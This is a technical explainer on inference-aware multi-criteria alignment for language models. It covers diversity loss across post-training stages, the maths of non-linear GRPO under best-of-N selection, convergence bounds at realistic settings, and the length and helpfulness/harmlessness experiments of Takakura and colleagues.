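A developer could try to reward variety directly. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely writes, by exactly the amount that makes all answers above a quality threshold equally likely at the optimum. In a chat experiment, the best version of this method produced a mean of 4.6 functionally distinct answers, compared with 4.0 or fewer for two standard algorithms, and it also scored higher on a second reward model not used in training. However, the threshold is hard to set when the reward is an average of the criteria. It would have to fall to 0.5 to include the two specialised responses above, and it would then also admit any response that scores a mediocre 0.5 on both criteria.

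*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes drawbacks of older ways to make responses more diverse. A bonus for randomness keeps some probability on every response, including terrible ones. A bonus for differences between responses can rank a varied but poor policy above a better one.

### Where post-training loses variety

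The theory describes an ideal optimum. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied a real family of models, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers published a checkpoint after every training stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning by the average distance between their sentence embeddings (numerical representations of the text).

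Two of the training routes have the same three stages. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The last stage is reinforcement learning. A third route applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. The table gives the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

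| Training route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before it answers) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep drop in Think to its training examples, which came from only two teacher models. An averaged reward is therefore only one of several causes of narrow output. These figures do not isolate its effect, because the reinforcement learning here used checkable tasks rather than conflicting criteria. RL-Zero kept its variety but performed much worse, with its variants solving 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

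Some of the lost diversity was desirable to lose, because it came from removing wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers compared the diversity of all answers with the diversity of the correct ones. Among correct answers, 83% of the loss remained for following formatting instructions and 57% to 64% for mathematics. On two sets of programming problems, 38% and less than 10% remained.

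The open-ended tasks matter more for users with different wishes. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of the pretrained model's diversity. In story writing, both Think and Instruct lost about 63%, although a judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues point out that the measure cannot show which viewpoints have disappeared. A model could keep varied outputs while dropping a viewpoint entirely.

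Repeated sampling also helps less when a model's answers are less varied. On algebra problems, RL-Zero trained for mathematics and Think with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time on one attempt, but RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised RL-Zero's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by 7. Switching off the reasoning did not restore the variety, so the researchers attribute the loss to the model's weights. Models used as starting points for best-of-N have usually been through similar training stages, and many already give less varied answers before any training on several criteria begins.

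### Scoring each criterion after its own selection

Inference-aware meta-alignment moves the combination of criteria to a later point. Takakura and colleagues first apply each criterion's decoding method, then measure the reward, and only then combine the results. For criterion i, with reward rᵢ and decoding method Tᵢ, let

Rᵢ[π] = E[ rᵢ(y) ], with y drawn from Tᵢ[π]

This is the average score on criterion i of the responses that a user receives when the system selects for criterion i. Training maximises

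g( R₁[π], …, R_m[π] ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where m is the number of criteria and g combines their scores into a single number. As in InfAlign, the KL penalty applies to the model before decoding. If every Tᵢ draws a single response and g is a weighted sum, the objective is the same as ordinary training on the weighted sum of rewards. With best-of-4 on each criterion, a response that is excellent for one user and useless to another can earn its place, because the second user's selection will usually discard it.

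GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues arrived at nearly the same objective by asking what a model should do when nobody knows exactly which reward is right. They draw a reward function at random from a distribution, take the best of n responses under it, and maximise the average reward. With a finite list of rewards, this is the IAMA objective with best-of-N and a weighted sum, before the KL penalty is added. Their version extends naturally to infinitely many rewards. IAMA is more general about decoding, since each criterion can use a different method.

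### Choosing how to combine the criteria

Takakura and colleagues consider a weighted sum, a minimum and a smooth minimum for g. If the weights are the shares of users who hold each preference, the weighted sum, w₁R₁ + … + w_mR_m, is the average satisfaction of a randomly chosen user.

Suppose that 80% of users want response A and 20% want response B, and that a user's reward is 1 for the wanted response and 0 for anything else. Without a KL penalty, standard training on the average reward puts all the probability on A, and the minority gets nothing. Let p be the probability of A. With best-of-4, the weighted sum is

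0.8 · (1 − (1 − p)⁴) + 0.2 · (1 − p⁴)

which is highest at p = 0.61. The majority then receives its response 98% of the time and the minority 86%.

The minimum, min(R₁, …, R_m), protects the lowest-scoring criterion. In the same example it leads to p = 0.5, and each group receives its response 94% of the time. However, a harder criterion can hold back the others. If no policy can score above 0.6 on harmlessness, the minimum does not reward raising helpfulness beyond 0.6, and the KL penalty will lower helpfulness again if that brings the model closer to the reference. During training, the reward also shifts abruptly to another criterion as soon as that one becomes the lowest.

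A smooth minimum softens both effects. One common form is

−(1/λ) · log( average of exp(−λRᵢ) )

which approaches the ordinary average as λ approaches zero and the strict minimum as λ grows. If one criterion stands at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, then with λ = 10 about 95% of the credit for a small improvement goes to the weaker criterion and 5% to the stronger.

All three choices depend on how a developer scales the rewards. Doubling every score from one reward model leaves best-of-N selection unchanged, but in a weighted sum it is equivalent to doubling that criterion's weight. The minimum is even more sensitive because it also depends on each reward's zero point. Adding a constant to one reward can change which criterion counts as the worst, though it doesn't change which policy maximises a weighted sum. Reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary zero point, so a developer who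 wants to use a minimum must first decide what level of helpfulness is as bad as a given level of harmlessness.

### Why the objective is not linear in the policy

If one policy always writes A and another always writes B, a user who wants A gets a reward of 1 from the first and 0 from the second. With a single draw, an even mixture of the two gives an expected reward of 0.5, halfway between, because expected reward is linear in the policy. With best-of-4, the mixture gives 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 0.94, which is the probability that at least one of the four draws is A. Soft best-of-N with τ = 0.25 gives about 0.98 in the limit of many draws.

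Under a linear objective, each response has a fixed value, so without a KL penalty a policy can reach the maximum by always writing the same response. Under the IAMA objective, the value of a response depends on which other responses the model writes, as it does under InfAlign's win rate after best-of-N. Non-linear GRPO, the solver that Takakura and colleagues propose, therefore recomputes the reward as the policy changes.

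GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues point out that with a single known reward, even best-of-N training has an optimal policy that always writes the same response. Variety becomes optimal when best-of-N selection is combined with several rewards. They prove that if m equally weighted rewards each favour a different response, scoring it 1 and all others 0, the only optimal policy gives each favoured response a probability of 1/m. This holds whenever at least two responses are drawn.

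The number of draws still affects how strongly training pushes towards that optimum. With two rewards, the pull back to an even split is about 200 times weaker at 16 draws than at 4, as calculated from the paper's formula for the curvature of the objective. Sixteen draws from even a lopsided model usually include both responses, so evening out the split gains little. The paper suggests using fewer draws in training than twice the number of rewards.

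### The comparison with meta-learning

The "meta" in the name comes from meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt well. The best-known method is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, designed for models that must learn a new task from a few examples. For task i with loss Lᵢ, MAML takes a gradient step from the shared weights θ and measures the loss afterwards. It chooses θ to minimise

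Σᵢ Lᵢ( θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ) )

where α is the step size. In IAMA, a criterion takes the place of a task, and a decoding method takes the place of the gradient step. Neither objective asks how good the shared model is before it adapts.

Adapting a model with a gradient step requires data from the new task and changes the weights, while decoding requires only a reward model and leaves the weights unchanged. A gradient step can also move the model towards outputs that it almost never produced before, whereas best-of-N can only select from responses that the model already produces.

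This changes what makes a good starting point. Suppose a model outputs one number, the target is 0 for one task and 1 for another, and a gradient step halves the distance to the target. With squared error as the loss, the best start for MAML is 0.5, and one step from there gives 0.25 or 0.75. But a model that always outputs 0.5 is useless for best-of-N because every draw is the same, so the model has to spread its outputs in advance.

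The two methods also differ in how far they are meant to generalize to new tasks. Finn and colleagues assume a large or infinite supply of tasks and generally test on tasks held out of training. The IAMA objective contains a fixed list of criteria, each with its own reward model. A user who wants something outside the list may benefit from the extra variety, but the objective does not ensure this.

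### A worked example

Takakura and colleagues solve one small case exactly. A response is a number y between 0 and 1, and the rewards are

r₁(y) = 1 − y² and r₂(y) = 1 − (1 − y)²

The first criterion's reward is highest at y = 0 and the second's at y = 1, as if some users wanted the shortest possible answer and others the longest. The average of the two rewards is 0.75 − (y − 0.5)², which is highest at 0.5 and lowest at the two ends. Standard training without a KL penalty therefore produces a model that always outputs 0.5 and earns 0.75 on each criterion. With a penalty and a reference model that spreads its outputs evenly, the optimum is a bell curve around 0.5. At β = 0.01, its standard deviation is 0.07, so the model almost never produces responses near either end.

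Now give each criterion its own best-of-N, with equal weights and no KL penalty. Let C(y) be the share of the model's outputs at or below y. Best-of-N for r₁ returns the smallest of the N draws, which exceeds y with probability (1 − C(y))^N. Best-of-N for r₂ returns the largest, which is at most y with probability C(y)^N. The average square of any number between 0 and 1 is the integral of 2t times the probability that the number exceeds t. This gives

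R₁ = 1 − ∫ 2y · (1 − C(y))^N dy

R₂ = 1 − ∫ 2(1 − y) · C(y)^N dy

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Maximising R₁ + R₂ is the same as minimising

∫ [ y · (1 − C)^N + (1 − y) · C^N ] dy

The value of C at one point does not enter the bracket at any other point, so it is enough to find the best C for each y separately. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives

( C / (1 − C) )^(N−1) = y / (1 − y)

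and therefore

C*(y) = y^a / ( y^a + (1 − y)^a ), where a = 1/(N − 1)

For N of at least 2, the bracket is a convex function of C, so C* minimizes it. C* also rises steadily from 0 at y = 0 to 1 at y = 1, as the cumulative share of a distribution must. The values of C* found separately for each y therefore define a policy, and that policy is optimal.

With N = 1, the bracket is linear in C, and its minimum is at C = 0 for y below one half and at C = 1 for y above it. This corresponds to a model that always outputs 0.5. With N = 2, the formula reduces to C*(y) = y, so the best model spreads its outputs evenly over the whole range. With N = 4, about 32% of the best model's outputs lie below 0.1, another 32% lie above 0.9, and 35% lie in between. As N grows, the best model approaches one that outputs each extreme half of the time.

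The rewards in the table below are calculated from these formulas, not taken from the paper. By symmetry, each single model gets the same reward on both criteria.

| Model | One draw | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged reward (always 0.5) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| IAMA optimum for N = 2 (uniform) | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.933 |
| IAMA optimum for N = 4 | 0.577 | 0.808 | 0.954 |
| Even mixture of 0 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.938 |
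| Two specialist models, each on its own criterion | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The uniform model overtakes the compromise when the system draws two responses, and with four draws, the model trained for N = 4 comes within 0.05 of the specialists. Training for the wrong number of draws reduces performance only slightly here. The model for N = 4 loses 0.025 with two draws, and the uniform model loses 0.021 with four.

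Users who receive a single response are worse off with either IAMA model than with the compromise. The model trained for four draws scores only 0.577 with these users because it so often writes responses that suit the other group.

The optimum keeps some outputs in the middle as a fallback for when none of the draws is close to ideal. With the even mixture, all four draws land on the wrong extreme one time in 16, and the user receives a response worth nothing. With the optimum for N = 4, a user who wants 0 receives something above 0.9 only about 1% of the time. The middling responses matter less as N grows, and with eight draws the even mixture already averages 0.996.

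### What the KL penalty does to the spread

In the example, the model can adopt any distribution without penalty. In real training, the KL penalty applies to every change from the reference model, which may already produce a narrow range of responses. If equal numbers of users instead want responses A and B, and the reference model writes A 99% of the time and B 1%, an even split has a KL divergence of 1.61 nats from the reference model.

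With best-of-4, the move raises the average reward from 0.52 to 0.94, which outweighs the KL penalty for the full move only if β is below about 0.26. With a single draw, the average reward is 0.5 for every split between A and B, so the move doesn't increase the reward in standard training, whatever β is. If the reference model never writes B, any model that does has infinite KL divergence from it, so the penalty rules out B for every positive β.

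## Non-linear GRPO, step by step

Reinforcement-learning software needs one number per response, but under the IAMA objective the value of a response depends on the model's other responses. Non-linear GRPO therefore scores each response by the rate at which the objective would rise if that response became slightly more likely, and updates the score as the policy changes. Takakura and colleagues keep the rest of GRPO unchanged.

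### Ordinary GRPO

A policy-gradient method makes a response more likely if its reward is higher than expected for that prompt, and less likely if it is lower. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which replaces the critic's prediction with the average reward of several responses sampled for the same prompt. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH problems from 46.8% to 51.7%.

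Takakura and colleagues built on an open-source library called TRL. The documentation page for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of that library, describes an update roughly as follows:

1. Draw M responses to a prompt from the current policy π_t and score them.
2. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage* A.
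3. Adjust the weights to increase the average of A · π(y)/π_t(y), minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model.

If four responses score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. When the software takes several gradient steps on the same responses, it also clips the ratio π/π_t, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. A response with a positive advantage then stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%.

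Why does a group average work as well as a trained critic? Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that subtracting it amounts to comparing every pair of responses in the group. Without the division by the standard deviation, the pair i and j contributes

½ · (rᵢ − rⱼ) · ( ∇log π(yᵢ) − ∇log π(yⱼ) )

to the gradient. Each comparison therefore shifts probability from the worse response to the better one, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. As the group grows, the error of the estimated gradient approaches that of an ideal method that knows the true expected reward for each prompt.

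DeepSeekMath used 64 responses per prompt, whereas Takakura and colleagues used eight, the default in TRL. With a fixed number of responses per update, larger groups mean fewer prompts, and Zhou and colleagues prove that an intermediate group size is best. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a closed-form formula for this size. Both analyses assume that each response's reward is independent of the other responses in the group, which is not true in non-linear GRPO, so their formulas do not carry over directly.

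### The first-order variation

Let π be the current policy and π′ any other policy. Mixing a small share ε of π′ into π gives the policy π + ε(π′ − π). The objective then changes to

R[π + ε(π′ − π)] ≈ R[π] + ε · Σ r̃(y) · ( π′(y) − π(y) )

where the sum runs over all responses y and the approximation becomes exact as ε shrinks. The function r̃, also written ∂R/∂π, is the *first-order variation* of R at π. It plays the role that the slope plays for a function of one variable: r̃(y) is high if shifting probability towards y would raise the objective quickly.

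*A mirror descent approach to maximum likelihood estimation in latent variable models* (2025) notes that this derivative is unique only up to an additive constant. Adding 5 to every r̃(y) changes nothing, because the differences π′(y) − π(y) sum to zero. GRPO also subtracts the group mean, so the constant doesn't affect training.

Replacing the objective with this approximation is called linearising it. The result is an ordinary expected reward, with r̃ in place of r, which standard GRPO can maximise. The approximation is only good near π, so the algorithm recomputes r̃ once the policy has moved. With a single draw and a single criterion, r̃ equals r, so non-linear GRPO reduces to standard GRPO.

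InfAlign's transformed reward is the same kind of derivative, but taken at the optimal policy, which nobody has in advance. Non-linear GRPO takes the derivative at the current policy, which a developer can sample from.

### The recomputed reward for best-of-N

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and r_max. As before, the best of N draws scores at most s with probability C(s)^N, where C(s) is the share of single responses that do. The average of a number between 0 and r_max equals r_max minus the integral of the probability that it is at most s. So

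R[π] = r_max − ∫ C(s)^N ds

with the integral running from 0 to r_max. Now mix in a small share ε of one response y. This changes C(s) by

ε · ( 1[r(y) ≤ s] − C(s) )

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. By the power rule, C(s)^N changes by N · C(s)^(N−1) times that amount. The part with −C(s) is the same whichever response was mixed in, so it belongs to the arbitrary constant and can go. What remains is

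r̃(y) = −∫ N · C(s)^(N−1) ds, integrated from s = r(y) to s = r_max

A response with the highest possible reward gets 0 and every other response gets a negative number, but only the differences matter. The difference between two responses is the integral of N · C(s)^(N−1) between their rewards. With N = 1, the difference is the gap between the rewards. With N = 4, a gap of 0.1 around the median counts as about 0.05, and the same gap at the very top counts as almost 0.4.

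InfAlign's formula for best-of-N is a special case of this general formula. Its objective is the win rate, and a response at rank u beats all N draws from the reference model with probability u^N. Replacing the reward with u^N gives the Φ(u) from the earlier section. The general formula uses raw rewards, and the developer estimates C from samples instead of assuming it is uniform, so the criteria can be correlated.

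### The recomputed reward for soft best-of-N

In the limit of many draws, the expected reward after soft best-of-N is the average of r · exp(r/τ) over the model's responses, divided by Z, the average of exp(r/τ). The quotient rule gives

r̃(y) = ( exp(r(y)/τ) / Z ) · ( r(y) − R[π] )

A response gets a positive recomputed reward only if it scores above R[π], the average reward that users already receive after selection. Below that level the recomputed reward is negative. It is lowest for responses that score exactly τ below R[π] and close to zero for much worse ones, since soft best-of-N almost never returns them. A terrible response can therefore have a higher recomputed reward than a mediocre one, and training does little to remove it.

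### Combining the criteria

Each criterion i has its own recomputed reward r̃ᵢ, found with its own reward model and decoding method. The chain rule combines them:

r̃(y) = Σᵢ ( ∂g/∂Rᵢ ) · r̃ᵢ(y)

The derivatives of a weighted sum are the fixed weights, while those of the minimum and the smooth minimum change during training as the scores change.

### Four samples by hand

Suppose the model writes four responses, A to D, which score r₁ = 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on the first criterion and r₂ = 1 − r₁ on the second. Each criterion uses best-of-2, and the two are weighted equally.

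The top response on r₁, D, gets 0. Each response further down the ranking gets the value of the response just above it minus N · q^(N−1) times the gap in reward between the two, where q is the share of samples at or below the lower one.

- From D to C the gap is 0.3 and q = 3/4. The product is 2 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45, so C gets −0.45.
- From C to B the gap is 0.2 and q = 1/2. This takes off another 0.20, so B gets −0.65.
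- From B to A the gap is 0.3 and q = 1/4. This takes off 0.15, so A gets −0.80.

The same steps on r₂ give the mirror image.

| Response | r₁ | r₂ | Average of r₁ and r₂ | r̃₁ | r̃₂ | Average of r̃₁ and r̃₂ | Minus the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.40 | +0.075 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.65 | −0.45 | −0.55 | −0.075 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.65 | −0.55 | −0.075 |
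| D | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.40 | +0.075 |

Ordinary GRPO on the average reward gives no learning signal for this group, because all four responses score 0.5. Non-linear GRPO makes A and D more likely and B and C less likely. Soft best-of-N with τ = 0.25 has the same effect, but stronger, with values of +0.14 for A and D and −0.14 for B and C.

Suppose that training has gone too far in one direction, and the next group contains three responses like D and one like A. Each response's average reward is still 0.5. The recomputed reward is −0.60 for each D and −0.20 for A, which leaves −0.10 and +0.30 after subtracting the mean. D, which training reinforced before, now loses probability, and A gains four times as much credit as in the first group. This is how the algorithm resists collapsing onto one kind of response. It only works when the rare kind appears in the group, because if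 all four samples are like D, every advantage is zero.

### Running it inside existing software

In code, the change to GRPO is a function that takes the rewards of one group and returns the recomputed ones. For best-of-N, most of the computation is sorting M numbers, while soft best-of-N doesn't require sorting. The amount of computation does not depend on N. A developer can train for best-of-16 with eight responses per prompt, whereas the unbiased max@k estimators described earlier need at least 16. A developer can also train for a variant that draws the number of responses from a Poisson distribution, so that number has no upper limit.

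Since only the reward changes, any later variant of GRPO can replace the original. Takakura and colleagues point out that the same change to the reward also works for objectives with just one criterion, such as the average reward of the worst 5% of responses, a risk measure from finance. An existing algorithm for that measure is a special case of theirs.

Takakura and colleagues switched off the division by the standard deviation to keep training stable. The division can give questions different weight according to their difficulty, but Hugging Face warns that without it, the size of each update depends on the raw scale of the rewards. In non-linear GRPO, the update size then also depends on N, because gaps near the top are multiplied by up to N. A learning rate that suits best-of-2 may therefore be too high for best-of-16.

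### When the updates reach the optimum

The convergence theorems describe an idealised learner that can adopt any probability distribution over responses, not only those that a particular network can represent. At each step it finds the policy that maximises

E[ r̃(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − L · KL(π ‖ π_t)

where the average is over responses from π, and the last term keeps the step small enough for the linear approximation to hold. The solution is

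π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(L/(L+β)) · π_ref(y)^(β/(L+β)) · exp( r̃(y)/(L+β) )

This update, with a KL term limiting each step, is a form of *mirror descent*. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses the version for an ordinary expected reward and proves that the probability of an optimal response never falls from one step to the next. But under the IAMA objective, the best response on a single criterion can lose probability, as D does in the second group.

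The proof requires the objective to be *concave*, which means that a mixture of two policies scores at least as well as the average of their separate scores. Without concavity, an algorithm that only follows the local slope can stop at a policy that beats its neighbours but is far from the best. The best-of-N objective is concave because mixing two policies mixes their C(s) in the same proportions, C^N is a convex function of C, and R subtracts the integral of C^N. Weighted sums, minimums and smooth minimums of concave objectives are also concave, so the guarantee extends to several criteria.

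Worst-of-N is the reverse case, because the expected reward of the worst of N draws is the integral of (1 − C(s))^N, which is convex. The even mixture of an always-A and an always-B policy, which scored 0.94 under best-of-4 for a user who wants A, scores 0.06 under worst-of-4, below the 0.5 average of the two policies' separate scores.

Soft best-of-N is neither concave nor convex. With τ = 0.25, a policy whose responses are always worth 0.6 scores 0.60, and a policy whose responses are worth 1.0 one time in ten and 0 otherwise scores 0.86. The average of these scores is 0.73, but an even mixture of the two policies scores only 0.69, because the many decent responses reduce the weight on the few excellent ones. Takakura and colleagues still apply non-linear GRPO to soft best-of-N. The algorithm runs in the same way, but it has no proof of convergence for this objective.

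The other requirement is smoothness. When the policy moves from π to π′, the objective may fall short of its linear approximation by at most L · KL(π′ ‖ π) for some constant L. For best-of-N, Takakura and colleagues prove this with

L = N(N − 1) · r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, L is 2 for best-of-2, 12 for best-of-4 and 240 for best-of-16, so the safe step shrinks quickly as N grows. If β is small, one step of this size in the four-sample example with N = 2 would raise the odds of A against B by about 8%.

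Write J for the whole objective, R minus the KL penalty, and π* for the policy that maximises it. If the learner knows r̃ exactly and solves every step exactly, then after T steps

J[π*] − J[π_T] ≤ β · KL(π* ‖ π₀) / ( (1 + β/L)^T − 1 )

The right-hand side shrinks exponentially for large T. While T is much smaller than L/β, it is close to L · KL(π* ‖ π₀)/T, so doubling the number of steps roughly halves it. *Mirror Descent for Deterministic Optimal Control* (2026) finds the same pattern in a different field: the error after n steps is proportional to 1/n without regularisation, and adding regularisation makes it shrink exponentially.

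A second theorem allows for errors. It concerns a policy picked at random from the training run, with later policies more likely to be picked, and bounds its average shortfall by

(β/2) · KL(π* ‖ π₀) / ( (1 + β/(2L))^T − 1 ) + 2(ε + δ)/β

Here ε bounds the average squared error in r̃ from using only M samples, and δ bounds the error from not solving each step exactly. The second term does not shrink with longer training. For best-of-N, ε is at most L²/M for responses of any length, because only the distribution of rewards has to be estimated, and each reward is a single number.

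### The bounds at realistic settings

The summary for general readers on the conference website refers to "mathematical guarantees that it finds the best solution". The figures below show how much the formulas guarantee with the settings of the helpfulness and harmlessness experiments, which used N = 4, M = 8 and 1,000 steps. The experiments started with β at 0.01 and then adjusted it automatically, but the figures assume a constant β of 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, so L = 12.

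The exponential decay is very slow here, with the error shrinking by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every 1,200 steps, which is longer than the whole run. The policy can still improve in the early phase. If the optimum is 1 nat away from the starting policy, the first theorem limits the shortfall to about 0.008 after 1,000 steps, which would be an excellent result. However, the theorem assumes an exact r̃, and eight samples give only an estimate.

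With M = 8, the limit on ε is 144/8 = 18, and the error term in the second theorem becomes 2 × 18/0.01 = 3,600, although no two policies can differ in expected reward by more than 1 on this scale. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take 288,000 responses per prompt. This calculation leaves out δ, which could only make the bound larger.

Part of the problem is that the limit on ε is loose. If the model's rewards on one criterion are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a direct calculation puts the average squared error at 0.048 or a little more, far below 18. But even 0.048 makes the error term 9.6, mainly because of the division by β, so a sharper estimate of ε would not solve the problem. The proof also allows the error at every step to push the policy in the most harmful direction, whereas real sampling errors are partly random and should tend to cancel over many prompts and small updates.

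So at these settings the theorem for inexact updates guarantees nothing. Many developers would not meet its conditions anyway, because TRL now sets β to zero by default, which makes the bound infinite. The concavity result is more useful in practice. It means that for best-of-N objectives, every local maximum in the space of policies is a global one, though training a network's weights can still get stuck. Experiments are needed to show whether non-linear GRPO finds good policies with eight samples.

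### How many samples the estimate needs

Takakura and colleagues tested the estimate of r̃ without a language model. They took a policy whose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slightly better one for which the share of responses scoring at most s is s^1.0001. The true gain after best-of-N is known exactly for these policies. With N = 4, for example, the expected reward rises from 0.8 to 0.800016. They then estimated the same gain from the recomputed rewards of M samples, for M from 2 to 32 and N = 1, 4, 8 and 16, and repeated each estimate 100,000 times.

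Larger values of N needed more samples for the same accuracy. The systematic error fell quickly as M grew and almost vanished once M was at least N, leaving mainly random error. Even when M was below N, the estimates were reasonably accurate compared with those for N = 1, which is ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO trains language models successfully with errors of that size, so the comparison is a sensible one.

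Some systematic error is unavoidable when M is small. Best-of-16 depends heavily on how the top few percent of responses differ from one another, which can't be estimated from eight samples because each represents an eighth of the distribution. Takakura and colleagues trained a language model with this setting, best-of-16 with eight samples per prompt, in their experiments on response length. The helpfulness experiments use N = 4 and M = 8, which keeps this error small. The test covers only one criterion, an even spread of rewards and a single small change of policy, so it can't show whether the remaining random errors cancel over a long training run.

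## Experiments on response length, helpfulness and harmlessness

Takakura and colleagues tested non-linear GRPO on language models in two settings, each with two conflicting rewards. In the first, the rewards depend on response length, which a program can count exactly. In the second, reward models score helpfulness and harmlessness. This setting is closer to how a developer would use IAMA, but the two qualities are harder to measure than length.

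### Two target lengths

The length test stands in for a situation where some users want short answers and others want long ones. Its rewards are

r₁(y) = −( (|y| − 50) / 256 )²

r₂(y) = −( (|y| − 150) / 256 )²

where |y| is the length of the response in tokens and 256 is the maximum length. A response of exactly 50 tokens gets 0 on the first reward, the highest possible score, and −0.15 on the second. Takakura and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct for 3,000 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used eight responses per prompt, equal weights on the two rewards and β = 0.0001. For comparison, they trained the same model with ordinary GRPO on the average of the two rewards.

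That average is highest at 100 tokens, a length that neither group of users wants. The untrained model's responses were spread roughly evenly in length, and after ordinary training they clustered around 100 tokens. The IAMA models instead wrote both short and long responses, and the split became sharper as the N used in training rose from 2 to 4, 8 and 16. This matches the prediction from the worked example with numbers between 0 and 1.

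The published plots show response lengths before selection, not rewards after it, but the reward formulas allow an estimate of what users would receive. The table gives the root-mean-square distance, in tokens, between the selected response's length and the user's target, taken over both targets. The estimates assume idealised models and ignore the KL penalty, which is tiny here.

| Model | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 |
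|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (always 100 tokens) | 50 | 50 |
| Untrained (lengths uniform from 0 to 256) | 62 | 36 |
| IAMA optimum for that number of draws | 41 | 21 |

With best-of-4 sampling, the untrained model would serve both groups better than the model trained on the average reward, because selection can make use of the variety in its responses. IAMA does better than either model.

The test is easy in one important respect, because the starting model already wrote responses of every length and training only had to change how often each length came up. If the starting model almost never satisfied a criterion, a group of eight samples would seldom contain a response worth reinforcing.

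Estimating the recomputed reward for best-of-16 from eight samples introduces a systematic error. Training with N = 16 still pushed the lengths further towards the two targets, so the error did no visible harm in this simple case.

Takakura and colleagues also trained for soft best-of-N, with τ at 0.09 and 0.1, and the lower temperature gave the sharper split. A split helps only when selection is fairly strong. At τ = 0.09, a response at the right target gets 5.4 times the weight of one at the wrong target. Once τ exceeds about 0.15, a model that writes two lengths equally far above and below 100 does no better after selection than one that always writes 100.

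### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The second test started from the reproduction of Alpaca 7B, a model from 2023. The prompts came from hh-rlhf, the public release of the helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues of Bai and colleagues. Two reward models built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored the responses during training, one for each criterion. The objective, before the KL penalty, was

w · R_helpful + (1 − w) · R_harmless

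with best-of-4 on each criterion. Each value of w produces one trained model, and a range of values traces out a front. The baseline models came from ordinary GRPO on the weighted sum of the raw rewards.

A fair comparison needs models that have moved equally far from their starting point. Using the same β would not ensure this, because the recomputed rewards are on a different scale from the raw ones. Takakura and colleagues therefore set a target KL divergence of 0.1 and adjusted β by up to 2% after every step, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. At the maximum rate, a tenfold change in β takes about 115 of the 1,000 training steps.

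Larger reward models, based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then scored the responses to the first 1,000 prompts of the validation set. When each model gave a single response, IAMA did not beat ordinary training. With best-of-4 and best-of-8, the IAMA models moved the Pareto front outward. The best-of-4 result also held with Mistral 7B Instruct as the starting model.

The paper reports these results only as plots, so it gives no exact figure for the gain. Takakura and colleagues write that the front moved "significantly" with best-of-8, but they describe no statistical test or repeated training runs. Chance differences between prompts should matter little, since with 1,000 prompts the standard error of an average score is only about 3% of the reward's standard deviation. Two runs of the same training method could differ by more than that. The three comparisons agree, which makes luck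 a less likely explanation but doesn't show how large the effect is.

The result for single responses is expected mathematically. Ordinary training directly maximises the weighted sum of single-draw rewards, so a model trained for another purpose can at best match that sum at the same KL divergence, as long as both runs come close to their optimum.

An outward shift of this front also means less than it would for ordinary models, because the objective measures helpfulness on responses selected for helpfulness, and harmlessness on responses selected for harmlessness. Suppose half of a model's responses score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the other half score the reverse. With best-of-4, the model scores 0.94 on both parts of the objective, but the responses selected for helpfulness have an average harmlessness of 0.06. The objective therefore rewards a model that can produce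 either a helpful response or a harmless one, even if none of its responses are both.

### Per token or per response?

The paper doesn't specify whether the divergence target of 0.1 is per response or per token, so it's unclear how far these models moved from their starting point. The paper's formulas define the divergence over whole responses. But the software it builds on, TRL's GRPO trainer, estimates the divergence at each token and logs the average over all tokens, according to the 2026 version of its source code (Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*). If the controller read that logged value, the target was 0.1 nats per token.

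At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response totals 10 nats, and a response of 256 tokens, which Hugging Face lists as the default length limit, totals about 26. The two readings differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so they describe very different experiments.

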